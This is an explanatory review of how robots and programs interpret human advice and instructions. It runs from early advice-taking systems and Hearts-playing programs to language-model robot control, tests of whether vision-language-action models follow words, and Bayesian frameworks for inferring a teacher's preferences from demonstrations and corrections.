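In *Programs with Common Sense*, McCarthy (1960) proposed a program called the Advice Taker, which people could improve "merely by making statements to it". In his example, someone sitting at a desk at home wants to get to the airport. The program's premises include that the car is also at home and that people can walk around a home and drive around the county. The program deduces a plan to walk to the car and drive to the airport, then starts on the first step.

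This works because the premises already include rules about what each action requires and achieves. When McCarthy presented the idea in 1958, the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel objected to his use of "at". The program infers that a person at a desk is at home if the desk is at home. But if "at" means "near", applying this rule enough times would put everything near everything else. Someone has to settle what the words refer to before we can trust the deductions.

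Frederick Hayes-Roth, Philip Klahr and Jack Mostow later developed a general framework for taking advice, which Najar and Chetouani summarise in five steps. Here they are for a robot told "never lift a full cup by the rim":

1. *Request or receive* the advice.
2. *Interpret* it, by converting the sentence into an internal form, such as a ban on rim grasps for any cup that is full.
3. *Operationalise* it. A robot that can't see into the cup needs a substitute for "full", such as the load on its motors when it lifts the cup a few millimetres.
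4. *Integrate* it with existing knowledge. The robot may already have a rule to grasp from above when cups stand close together, and the two rules conflict.
5. *Evaluate* it, for example by checking whether the robot now spills less.

Najar and Chetouani note that many systems merge the last three steps into one learning process.

### "Avoid taking points"

In Hearts, players take turns putting down one card each, and must follow the suit of the first card if they can. Whoever plays the highest card of that suit wins the round, called a trick, and takes all its cards. Hearts and the queen of spades carry penalty points.

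Mostow wrote a program called FOO, short for First Operational Operationaliser, that converts advice about the game into procedures. A person first has to write the advice in FOO's formal language. *Example Learning System*, a set of lecture notes, traces the main steps for "avoid taking points":

1. FOO replaces "avoid" and "trick" with their definitions. The advice becomes: make sure that I take no points while the players put down their cards and the winner takes them.
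2. It considers the two stages separately. Nobody takes points by putting down a card, so only the moment when the winner takes the cards matters.
3. It compares "the winner takes a card" with "I take a point card". These can be the same event if I am the winner and the card carries points, so the advice becomes: don't win a trick that contains points.
4. The player still can't act on this, because the winner and the full set of cards are unknown until everyone has played. After several more steps, FOO arrives at a rule about the player's own card: if I am following suit and the trick may contain points, play a low card.

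Suppose the opening card is the eight of spades, and the next player holds the four, jack and king of spades. Someone may still play the queen, so the rule recommends the four, which cannot win. If the player's lowest spade were the nine, the rule would recommend it, but it might win the trick and collect a heart from someone who has no spades. Because the final rule uses only what the player can see, it no longer guarantees the result the teacher asked for.

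Other advice refers directly to hidden facts. Mostow (1983), in *A Problem-Solver for Making Advice Operational*, gives the example of not leading a suit in which some opponent has no cards left. A player cannot look at the opponents' hands but can remember who failed to follow that suit earlier. A player can also count cards. If every card of the suit has been played or is in the player's own hand, the opponents have none. Neither test detects an opponent who has just run out and hasn't yet failed to follow suit.

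The same advice can lead to very different procedures depending on the order of the transformations. Mostow's next system, BAR, still needed a user to choose among plans.

Even executable rules don't determine which card to play. In *Learning to Use Operational Advice*, Fürnkranz, Pfahringer and colleagues used 11 pieces of Hearts advice that Mostow's work had made executable. Some recommended cards, and others described the situation, such as whether the queen of spades was out. The recommendations often overlapped or conflicted, and sometimes they allowed every legal card.

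The team built one player that gave each recommendation an equal vote, and another that used reinforcement learning to decide how much weight to give each recommendation in each kind of situation. In three tournaments of 100,000 games against a voting player and a random one, the learning player averaged 3.5 to 3.9 penalty points per game, compared with 4.2 to 4.4 for the voting player and 6.9 to 7.2 for the random player. So the advice was useful even without learning, and learning when to apply it brought a smaller further gain. Following only the recommendation with the highest weight worked less well than adding up the weights.

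FOO built a player from scratch before any game had begun. In *Brainstormer*, Jones (1990) points out that advice given during a task has to be related to the problem the learner is stuck on, and people leave out details they expect the listener to supply. His planning program took proverbs as advice about terrorist crises. From a proverb that people who suffer too much will break the law, it inferred an explanation for a hostage-taking and proposed building housing for refugees. Nearly all of that plan came from the program's own knowledge, so it is hard to tell whether the adviser meant anything like it.

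### Rules, parsers, demonstrations and rewards

Before large language models, researchers had four main ways to connect sentences to a learner's states and actions. They differ mostly in what people have to provide.

The most direct is for the teacher to write the advice as a program. In a system by Maclin and Shavlik (1996), in *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners*, an observer watches the learner and occasionally writes instructions in a simple programming language. The system inserts them into the neural network that estimates the value of each action. Suppose the advice is "if the cup is between the jaws and the jaws are open, close them". A new unit in the network receives a weight of 4 from each condition and has a bias of −6. Its output is

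$$\sigma(4c_1+4c_2-6),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are 1 if the conditions hold and 0 otherwise. The output is 0.88 when both hold and 0.12 when only one does. A positive connection from this unit raises the estimated value of closing the jaws.

Because the advice consists of ordinary network weights, later experience can refine or override it. Maclin and Shavlik found that good advice significantly increased expected reward, no matter when in training it was given. But the teacher has to know the programming language and the names of the learner's inputs.

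A *semantic parser* removes part of this burden by translating ordinary sentences into a formal language, though someone must first write the correct translations of many example sentences. In 2006, Yuk Wah Wong and Raymond Mooney trained a parser on 300 pieces of coaching advice for simulated robot football. About 89% of the translations it produced were correct, but it often produced none, so it correctly translated only about 62% of the sentences. The game's designers had already handled operationalisation by defining how the formal language affected the players, so the parser only had to handle interpretation.

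Pairing commands with demonstrations avoids the formal annotations. In 2011, David Chen and Mooney trained a system on written directions through virtual corridors and the routes people took when following them. The system had to work out which words went with which parts of a route. It followed about 54% of single sentences correctly but reached the destination for only 16% of complete sets of directions, where one mistake could make the later steps fail.

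Branavan, Chen and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning for Mapping Instructions to Actions*, needed neither translations nor demonstrations. In 2009, they trained a program to carry out Microsoft's help articles on a Windows computer by trying actions and observing the results. It chose among possible actions $a$ in situation $s$ with probability

$$p(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{\theta\cdot\phi(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\theta\cdot\phi(s,a')}},$$

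where $\phi$ lists features of the action, such as whether a word in the sentence resembles the label on a button, and $\theta$ holds their weights.

It was hard to check automatically whether the computer's problem had been solved, so the reward used a rough substitute. If no word in the next sentence matched anything on the screen, an earlier action had probably been wrong, and the program received −1. Otherwise the reward was positive, and higher when the program's actions accounted for more of the words.

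Suppose the sentence is "click Run", the screen shows items labelled "Run" and "Search", and the only feature is whether an item's label matches a word in the sentence. With a starting weight of 0, each item has a 50% probability of being chosen. If the program clicks "Run" and receives a reward of 1, the weight rises by $1\times(1-0.5)=0.5$. If it clicks "Search" and receives −1, the weight changes by $-1\times(0-0.5)$, which is also a rise of 0.5. Either way, the probability of choosing the matching item rises to 62%. The same weight also makes the program more likely to choose the matching item when the label is new to it.

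With 70 training articles, this method came within 11% of a fully supervised version's performance, and within 4% when people annotated a small share of the articles. The task was easier on a screen, though, because buttons have words on them, while a cup has no label for a robot to match to the word "cup".

Help articles also don't always mention every click. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Branavan, Zettlemoyer and Barzilay extended the method to instructions that state a goal without the steps. Their program learned which commands lead from one screen to another and used this to fill in the missing steps.

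### What language models changed

Researchers now use large language models for most of the interpretation step, and have connected them to robots in several ways. The models can handle ordinary wording without a purpose-built parser, and they contain much of the background knowledge that earlier programmers had to write down.

A language model can turn an instruction into a *reward function*. In *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023) had a model set target values for quantities such as an object's height, and a separate optimiser searched for movements that reached them. For "hold the cup higher", the reward could be $-(h-0.3)^2$, where $h$ is the cup's height in metres. The language model needs no information about the robot's motors. The method reliably handled 90% of 17 tasks for a simulated four-legged robot and a simulated robot hand and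 arm, compared with 50% for a system in which the model wrote programs from a fixed set of basic skills.

A language model can also turn verbal instructions into programs that control a robot. In *Code as Policies*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022) gave a language model examples of code that called functions for recognising objects and moving the arm, and the model then wrote new programs for new instructions. These programs can include loops and arithmetic, so the robot can follow "put the blocks in a row, 10 cm apart" without a separate skill for that task. The robot can still do only what the functions allow.

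A model can also divide an instruction into *subgoals*, such as "open the drawer", for a lower-level policy to carry out. Alternatively, developers can give the instruction directly to a vision-language-action model, which combines interpretation and operationalisation in one network. There is then no written intermediate rule to show how the instruction was interpreted.

When a policy takes words as input, a person can easily change the instruction during a task, because the policy chooses a new action several times a second and can receive new words each time. In *Interactive Language*, Lynch, Wahid and colleagues (2022) trained a robot to push blocks around a table, using hundreds of thousands of recorded movements with written descriptions. They estimated that it succeeded at 93.5% of 87,000 different short commands. For a longer task, such as arranging the blocks in a smiley face, a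 person could plan the steps and guide the robot through them by talking to it continuously.

*Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) leaves more of the interpretation to the machine. A vision-language model receives camera images and the user's remarks, and issues short commands to a vision-language-action model. If someone says "that's not trash" while the robot is clearing a table, the vision-language model has to identify which object "that" refers to and choose a command that stops the robot from throwing it away. To train the vision-language model, the team took recordings of robot skills and had another model generate remarks that could have led to them.

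They tested the system on clearing tables, making sandwiches and fetching groceries, with three kinds of robot. Its accuracy in following instructions averaged 40% higher than when GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, issued the commands to the same lower-level policy. GPT-4o has a large vocabulary, so the gap suggests that understanding a request isn't enough to choose a command that will work for a particular robot in a particular scene.

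### Do robots follow the words?

Just as one model in the Imitator Game sometimes succeeded with the wrong video, a robot can complete the right task without using the instruction. If every training recording of a certain kitchen shows a mug going onto the shelf, the policy can learn to put the mug on the shelf whenever it sees that kitchen. Information theory sets a limit on how much the words can matter in such data:

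$$I(A;L\mid O)\le H(L\mid O).$$

The left side is how much the instruction $L$ reveals about the action $A$ once the image $O$ is known. The right side is how uncertain the instruction is, given the image. If each scene always comes with the same instruction, both sides are 0, and the policy can fit the training data just as well without using the words.

Suppose that 95% of the recordings in the kitchen have the instruction "put the mug on the shelf" and 5% have "put the mug in the sink". The uncertainty is 0.20 nats, compared with 0.69 for an even split. A policy that ignores the words and always puts the mug on the shelf would be right 95% of the time on a test with the same proportions.

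Two studies from 2025 looked for this problem in LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated household tasks on which leading models scored above 90%. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues varied seven things separately, including the camera's viewpoint, the robot's starting position, the lighting and the wording of the instruction. Moderate changes to the viewpoint or starting position reduced success rates from 95% to below 30%, but rewording the instruction made little difference. Further tests suggested that this was because the models tended to ignore the instruction completely, not because they understood the paraphrases.

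*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) changed the objects, their starting positions, the instructions and the surroundings. Models that had scored above 90% on the original tasks fell to 0.0%. They kept making the same grasping movement after the researchers replaced the target with an unrelated object, and their actions stayed the same when the instruction was corrupted or consisted of meaningless text. Because the fall to zero combines failures of vision and language, the unchanged response to meaningless text is much more specific evidence that the words had little influence.

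The tested models had been fine-tuned on a small set of tasks in fixed scenes, where a model can do well by memorising. The results therefore don't show that every vision-language-action model ignores instructions, and newer models may do better. Testing whether a model ignores instructions requires giving it different instructions in the same scene.

The diagnosis suggests giving the policy several instructions for the same view, but collecting such data by hand is slow. In *CAST*, Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a vision-language model to propose other instructions that would have made sense at the same point in existing recordings of robots navigating, along with actions to match. Training on these counterfactual examples raised the success rate by 27% in tests across three indoor and outdoor environments, without any new recordings. Similarly, in CLAP's flower test, described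 earlier, the robot stopped reaching for the wrong flower once its training included more combinations of named flowers.

### When the words leave the action open

Language models have nearly solved the correspondence problem for instructions such as "put the red cup on the top shelf", provided the robot can see and reach both the cup and the shelf. Other advice depends on information that the sentence doesn't contain, so more varied data may not be enough to solve the problem for it.

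"Put it there" has no definite meaning without a gesture, a glance or an earlier remark. In *Gesture-Informed Robot Assistance via Foundation Models* (2023), Lin, Cui and colleagues gave a language model descriptions of a person's gestures along with the words. In tabletop tasks that involved pointing, success was 70% higher than with their baseline. But pointing is imprecise. An error of 5 degrees in the estimated direction becomes about 17 cm at a distance of 2 metres, enough to pick out the wrong cup. A language model can rule out places where a cup would fall over, but it can't choose between two equally sensible spots.

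"Gently" has to become a force or a speed. The programs in *Code as Policies* could turn vague words such as "faster" into numbers that suited the context, and a model could likewise guess that an egg needs a lighter grip than a hammer. But the opaque carton from the discussion of video needs a grip of about 1 newton when empty and 11 when full, so if the model translates "gently" as 3 newtons, the robot will drop the full carton. A better translation is a procedure in which the robot grips lightly, lifts slightly and tightens its grip if the carton slips. This is operationalisation in Mostow's sense, and it requires a sensor that can detect slipping. A policy whose actions are only positions and gripper openings cannot express this procedure directly.

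If a teacher facing a robot asks it to move a cup 10 cm to the left, meaning her left, and the robot uses its own left, the cup will end up 20 cm from where she wants it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?*, tested nine vision-language models on spatial descriptions that were ambiguous in this way. The models tended to follow the conventions of English, but their answers were inconsistent. They had trouble adopting another viewpoint when asked to, and failed to follow the conventions of other languages. Better spatial reasoning would fix some of these errors, but it would not help when the teacher changes her frame of reference without mentioning it, as people did in the user study in *Reference-Based Manipulation*.

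In that situation the robot should ask. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) have a language model list several possible actions and score each one. They use a set of instructions with known answers to choose a cut-off, so that the actions scoring above it include the right one with a chosen probability, say 85%. If only one action passes, the robot carries it out, and if several do, it asks. With scores of 0.55 for the robot's left and 0.40 for the teacher's, and a cut-off of 0.2, it would ask which she meant. The guarantee is an average over instructions like those used to choose the cut-off, so it may not hold for a teacher who speaks very differently. A model that gives the wrong "left" a high score would also need a low cut-off to include the right one, and the robot would then ask many questions.

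Advice may also presuppose an ability the learner lacks. A language model asked how to clean up a spilled drink may suggest a vacuum cleaner to a robot that has none. SayCan, a system published by Michael Ahn and colleagues in 2022, deals with this by multiplying two estimates for each skill $k$ the robot has:

$$\text{score}(k)=p(k\text{ is useful}\mid \text{instruction})\times p(k\text{ succeeds}\mid\text{current state}).$$

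The system chooses each action by multiplying two scores. A language model estimates how useful the action would be for following the instruction, and a value function learned from the robot's own experience estimates its chance of success. If "wipe the table" has a usefulness of 0.6 but no chance of success because the robot isn't holding a sponge, it scores 0. "Find a sponge", with a usefulness of 0.3 and a 0.9 chance of success, scores 0.27, so the robot does that first. On 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, the system chose a suitable plan 84% of the time, compared with 67% without the value function, and carried out the task 74% of the time.

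A ranking puts some skill at the top even when every option is bad. If a teacher tells a two-jawed gripper to roll a pen between its fingers, the best available skill may be to pick up the pen, but the robot should say that it can't do what she asked. Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in *Do What? Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Reject the Impossible*, trained a model to recognise instructions about objects that aren't there, and to ask for clarification or suggest an alternative. It improved detection of such instructions by 97.56% over the baselines, and successful responses to them by 50.78%. A missing object is easier to recognise than a missing ability, because a camera image can show that there is no cup on the counter but not that the gripper is too weak to lift one.

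## A common framework for demonstrations and advice, and its failures

A teacher who wants a robot to keep coffee away from her laptop can carry the cup around the laptop herself, push the robot's arm aside, or say "not over the laptop". The robot needs a different mapping for each signal, but all of them are evidence of the same preference. Najar and Chetouani therefore ask whether interpreting any teaching signal could be one general correspondence problem. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

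1. A learner can't use a demonstration until it has mapped the teacher's states and actions to its own.
2. A learner can't use a word, gesture or button press until it has mapped the signal to something in its own task.
3. Demonstrations and advice both carry information about the same thing, the task.
4. Researchers could therefore treat both mappings as one problem, and methods for one may help with the other.

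Movements and words both need interpreting, but the same method may not work for both. Najar and Chetouani leave this question open but offer some support for a shared method. Griffith and colleagues' rule for combining praise with a learned policy is mathematically equivalent to a rule for working out what an instruction means. But praise and instructions are both advice, so this equivalence doesn't show that a method for words would work on hand movements. Najar and Chetouani also cite evidence that hearing phrases about the hand or foot activates the matching movement areas of the human brain. This suggests a link between words and actions, but not that one algorithm could learn to interpret both.

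A common framework also has to allow for advice that does not resemble the behaviour it asks for. By Nehaniv and Dautenhahn's error measure, the best response to "turn left" would be to repeat the sentence. A definition of success that covers advice must therefore refer to what the teacher wants rather than how closely the learner matches her.

The other difference is that a robot always executes a joystick command but may decline an instruction. Both signals still need a meaning, so the argument holds, but the difference affects what the learner can infer. A joystick recording shows the commanded action and its result, and the teacher can correct the arm as soon as it moves the wrong way. If the robot misunderstands an instruction, the recording shows the result of a different action from the one the teacher requested.

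### Inferring what the teacher wants

Cederborg and Oudeyer (2014) had already proposed such a definition in *A social learning formalism for learners*. They treat demonstrations, glances, remarks, button presses and brain signals as *information sources* that each give partial and ambiguous evidence about what the teacher wants.

Let $u$ be the teacher's utility function, which scores each action $a$ in each state $s$. Let $\Omega$ be the rule by which she produces a signal $f$, given the situation, the history $h$ of earlier interactions and her utility function. The rule may involve chance. A learner that knows $\Omega$ can infer $u$ by Bayes' rule:

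$$P(u\mid f,s,a,h)\propto P_\Omega(f\mid s,a,h,u)\,P(u).$$

Failed demonstrations are awkward for any definition based on similarity. Suppose a teacher throws a basketball at a hoop and misses. Under such a definition, a learner with the same body could achieve zero error by missing in exactly the same way. Cederborg and Oudeyer instead treat the miss as evidence that the teacher wants the ball in the hoop, so a learner that can score should do so.

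The paper develops the formalism through seven set-ups. The learner knows $\Omega$ in the simplest one and has to learn it in the next. For example, a teacher with plus and minus buttons might compare each action with the best one she has seen, or only with the average of the previous two. If the best was worth 8, the previous two averaged 4 and the new action is worth 5, she would press minus under the first rule and plus under the second. A learner that already knows the task from demonstrations can check which rule fits her presses, then use the buttons to learn a task that she hasn't demonstrated.

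In the final set-up, which has a real person in an ordinary environment, Cederborg and Oudeyer define success by the teacher's *informed preferences*, meaning what she would want if she knew everything she considers relevant. For instance, she may be pleased with a clean flat, but would not be if she knew the cleaning had disturbed the neighbours. No sensor measures informed preferences, so nobody can calculate exactly how well the learner is doing.

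### Reward-rational choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a framework that is easier to apply. They treat every signal as a choice $c$ from a set of options $\mathcal{C}$. A *grounding function* $\psi$ maps each option to one or more learner trajectories $\xi$, and the teacher tends to choose options whose trajectories have a high reward $r$:

$$P(c\mid r,\mathcal{C})=\frac{\exp\!\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\psi(c)}[r(\xi)]\big)}{\sum_{c'\in\mathcal{C}}\exp\!\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\psi(c')}[r(\xi)]\big)}.$$

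$\beta$ measures how rational she is. At $\beta=0$ she chooses at random, and at very high values she almost always picks the best option. The learner applies Bayes' rule to this formula to infer which rewards would explain her choice.

| Signal | Options | Trajectories the grounding function gives |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration, by guiding the robot's arm | Every trajectory she could have shown | The one she showed |
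| Correction, by pushing the moving arm | Every push she could have made | The planned trajectory, bent smoothly to include the push |
| Instruction | Every instruction she could have given | All those that fit the words, with equal probability |

If the teacher guides the arm around the laptop, her demonstration is evidence against any reward function that gives a higher value to the shorter path over the laptop than to the path she chose.

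A push affects the whole trajectory. Suppose a person pushes the arm 6 cm sideways halfway through, and the grounding function reduces the shift linearly to zero at both ends. The trajectory then shifts by 3 cm a quarter and three quarters of the way along. The learner compares this new trajectory with those that other pushes would have produced.

For the instruction, suppose the robot can leave the cup alone or carry it around the laptop, and the teacher can say "not over the laptop" or "stop". "Not over the laptop" fits both trajectories, while "stop" fits only leaving the cup. If she wants the cup delivered, suppose carrying it has a reward of 2 and leaving it has a reward of 0. The average reward of the trajectories that fit is then 1 for "not over the laptop" and 0 for "stop", so with $\beta=1$ she says "not over the laptop" with probability $e/(e+1)\approx0.73$. If she wants the cup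 left alone, the two rewards are reversed, the averages are 1 and 2, and she says "not over the laptop" with probability 0.27. A learner that starts with even priors and hears "not over the laptop" therefore assigns probability 0.73 to her wanting the cup delivered. Leaving the cup alone would also obey the literal instruction, but if she had wanted that, she would probably have said "stop".

The formula also lets a learner combine signals by multiplying their probabilities, provided the signals are conditionally independent given the reward. In Jeon and colleagues' simulations, demonstrations were the most informative signal at the start, and asking which of two trajectories was better became more useful later.

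The grounding function $\psi$ is the correspondence, since it specifies which learner trajectories count as equivalent to the teacher's signal. Jeon and colleagues' formula assumes that the learner already has this function. That is reasonable when the teacher guides the robot's own arm, but if she demonstrates with her bare hand, $\psi$ must include all of the retargeting. For instructions, Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that learning which trajectories fit the words is a key difficulty. Their framework therefore unifies what a learner does after it has solved the correspondence problem. Cederborg and Oudeyer's framework includes learning the mapping, but the calculation can quickly become intractable.

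A wrong grounding function can lead the robot to infer the opposite of what the teacher meant. Suppose she can say only "left" or "right", and the cup is worth 1 on the side she wants and 0 on the other. When she says "left", the robot should assign a probability of 0.73 to her wanting the cup on her left. If she is facing the robot and it takes "left" to mean its own left, it assigns that probability to the wrong side.

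### Options the teacher does not have

The learner can also be wrong about which options the teacher has. Suppose a robot believes a teacher can put a cup on the counter (A), the low shelf (B) or the high shelf (C), but she can't reach the high shelf. The robot considers two hypotheses equally likely: she likes the high shelf best, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for A, B and C, or she likes the low shelf best, with rewards of 0, 1 and 0. She puts the cup on the low shelf.

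| | Probability of B if she likes the high shelf best | Probability of B if she likes the low shelf best |
|---|---|---|
| Options A, B and C, as the robot assumes | $\dfrac{e}{1+e+e^2}\approx0.245$ | $\dfrac{e}{1+e+1}\approx0.576$ |
| Options A and B, as in reality | $\dfrac{e}{1+e}\approx0.731$ | $\dfrac{e}{1+e}\approx0.731$ |

The robot gives the low-shelf hypothesis a probability of $0.576/(0.245+0.576)\approx0.70$ because it mistakes her inability to reach the high shelf for a preference. The correct probability is 0.50, since someone who can't reach the high shelf would behave the same way under both hypotheses.

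More demonstrations make this worse. Each one multiplies the odds in favour of the low-shelf hypothesis by about 2.35, even if she leaves the cup on the counter, because the robot treats every failure to use the high shelf as evidence against the high shelf. After five demonstrations, the robot assigns the low-shelf hypothesis a probability of 99%.

In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) studied which errors of this kind do the most harm. They simulated teachers and learners in four grid worlds containing lava, and gave the learners a wrong set of options. They measured *regret*, the reward lost by using the wrong set instead of the right one. Regret is negative when the error helps.

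| Options the learner assumes | Can the teacher choose the best option? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Some of hers missing | Yes | 0.04 |
| Extra ones added | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing and some added | Yes | −0.001 |
| Extra ones added | No | 0.228 |
| Some missing and some added | No | 2.059 |

The shelf example belongs in the fourth row if the teacher likes the high shelf best, and in the second row if she likes the low shelf best. In the second case, the error helps by moving the robot towards her actual preference.

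Most errors did no damage, and the median regret was 0 in every row. The high average in the last row comes from a few cases with very high regret, the worst at 24.7. These happen when the teacher's choice is the worst of the options the learner considers. In one example, the teacher has two bad routes and takes the one with slightly less lava. The learner overlooks the other route and imagines several shorter ones with less lava, so it concludes that she likes long routes and lava.

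A robot risks this kind of error if it assumes its teacher can do whatever it can, because each body has abilities that the other lacks. Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers err towards a large set of assumed options, which makes the case in the last row less likely. This advice has limits, because the robot's only mistake in the shelf example was to assume one option too many. They also suggest that a robot could check its assumptions with the teacher. If she does something outside the assumed set, the robot can detect that the set is wrong and fall back on a safe policy.

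### Concepts the learner does not represent

Even with the right options and grounding function, a learner can't infer a preference about something it doesn't represent. Suppose a robot is carrying a cup, and its reward can depend only on the cup's tilt and height above the table. The teacher pushes the arm away from her laptop, and the push also lifts the cup a little. The learner may conclude that she wants cups carried higher.

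Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, call this misalignment between the human's and the robot's representations. Let $\phi_T(s)$ be the features the teacher uses to judge a situation $s$, and $\phi_L(s)$ the learner's. Their alignment score is

$$-\min_F\sum_s\lVert F^\top\phi_L(s)-\phi_T(s)\rVert^2-\lambda\dim(\phi_L).$$

The first term measures how well a linear transformation $F$ can recover the teacher's features from the learner's. If the teacher thinks of the distance to the laptop in centimetres and the robot stores it in inches, $F$ recovers it exactly by multiplying by 2.54. If the robot stores only tilt and height, no $F$ can recover the distance. The second term penalises each extra feature, with weight $\lambda$, because irrelevant features let the learner pick up accidental patterns.

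Bobu and colleagues reviewed more than 100 papers and concluded that better-structured representations improve alignment but require more effort from people. A designer can list features by hand but will rarely think of everything that matters to a user. A neural network can instead learn features from raw observations, but it needs a lot of varied data. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) adds that built-in structure helps only if it is correct, since a robot with the wrong structure may misinterpret its teacher.

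### Noticing that something is missing

A learner that tracks its uncertainty can still fail to detect a missing feature. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) points out that a learner normally calculates which of its hypotheses is most likely without checking whether any of them is right. The paper's learner also estimates how well its best hypothesis explains what the person did, and gives less weight to demonstrations and corrections it can't explain.

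The rationality parameter $\beta$ can serve as this estimate. The fitted $\beta$ is high when a known feature explains the push, and low when none does, because the push then looks random. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), the robot updates its reward as usual when $\beta$ is above a threshold, and otherwise asks the person to teach it a new feature.

A low $\beta$ could also mean that the teacher was clumsy. The method can miss a gap if a known feature offers a plausible but wrong explanation. For example, if the push away from the laptop also raises the cup, height may explain the push well enough to keep $\beta$ above the threshold.

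Sometimes the learner has the feature but the demonstrations don't show how much it matters. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give each feature $i$ its own rationality $\beta_i$, which describes how carefully the teacher attended to it. The probability of a demonstration then depends only on the products $\beta_i\theta_i$, where $\theta_i$ is the feature's weight in the reward. If a product is close to 0, the teacher may not care about the feature, or she may care but have been concentrating on something else, such as keeping a cup upright.

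Their robot looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations. If the cup passes the laptop at 29, 30 and 31 cm, the teacher was probably controlling the distance, but she probably wasn't if it passes at 12, 28 and 45 cm. The robot compares each feature's variance with the variance in simulated behaviour that does or doesn't control that feature. It then tells the teacher which feature it is unsure about and asks for more demonstrations.

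Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. Demonstrations given after such an explanation raised the learned reward's score by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. Demonstrations without guidance lowered it by 0.018, and those given after people watched the robot's current behaviour lowered it by 0.016. The differences were statistically significant but small. The explanation always named the right feature, so the study didn't test the detection step. The learner also gave extra weight to the named feature only in the explanation condition, so the main comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the explanation itself.

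*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses the same kind of detection to choose which preferences to ask people about. Both methods start from a list of candidate features, so neither can discover a feature that isn't on it.

### Teaching the missing feature

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) have the person teach the robot only the missing feature. An alternative is for the robot to ask for more demonstrations of the whole task and learn a new reward from raw observations. To teach closeness to a laptop, the person guides the robot's arm from directly above the laptop to a position far away. Closeness should decrease along the way, so each earlier position should score higher than every later one. A single movement through 10 positions therefore gives 45 comparisons.

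In tests with a real arm and a simulated user study, this method needed less data than learning a reward from whole demonstrations, and its rewards generalised better. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* reports collecting 20 such movements for most features and 40 for complex ones, such as whether the arm is between two objects. The teacher must also know which feature the robot lacks and be able to show it by moving the arm.

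A person can name a feature directly in words. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), FLEX uses a language model to edit the robot's features after each correction. If someone says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", FLEX adds distance to the laptop as a feature, generalises it to all electronics, and removes features that no longer seem relevant, such as distance to a wooden bowl. The language model also writes the code that computes the new feature. The robot then learns the features' weights from demonstrations.

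FLEX thus uses advice to identify what matters and demonstrations to estimate how much it matters. This separation is useful but too strict, because some advice conveys both. For example, "Stay even further away from the laptop" is also about how much the distance matters, and FLEX ignores that part.

In a navigation test that needed all three kinds of edit, FLEX scored 0.99, where 1 is the best possible behaviour and 0 the worst. A method that could only add features scored 0.69, and one that started with a long list and removed features scored 0.83. When the same language model rewrote the whole feature set in one step, it scored 0.78, so dividing the job into separate edits also helped.

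Twelve people then typed corrections to a simulated arm over five rounds per method, with the objects changing between rounds. They rated FLEX better at understanding their intent than the two more limited methods. The team also got good rewards by combining these corrections with expert demonstrations on a real arm.

The researchers told participants which preferences to teach, such as keeping coffee away from electronics, so the study didn't test unusual ones. FLEX relies on the language model's common sense, which the researchers say breaks down for personal or counterintuitive preferences. If a teacher wants coffee kept away from a wooden bowl because coffee would stain it, the model might remove the bowl from the robot's features the next time she mentions her laptop.
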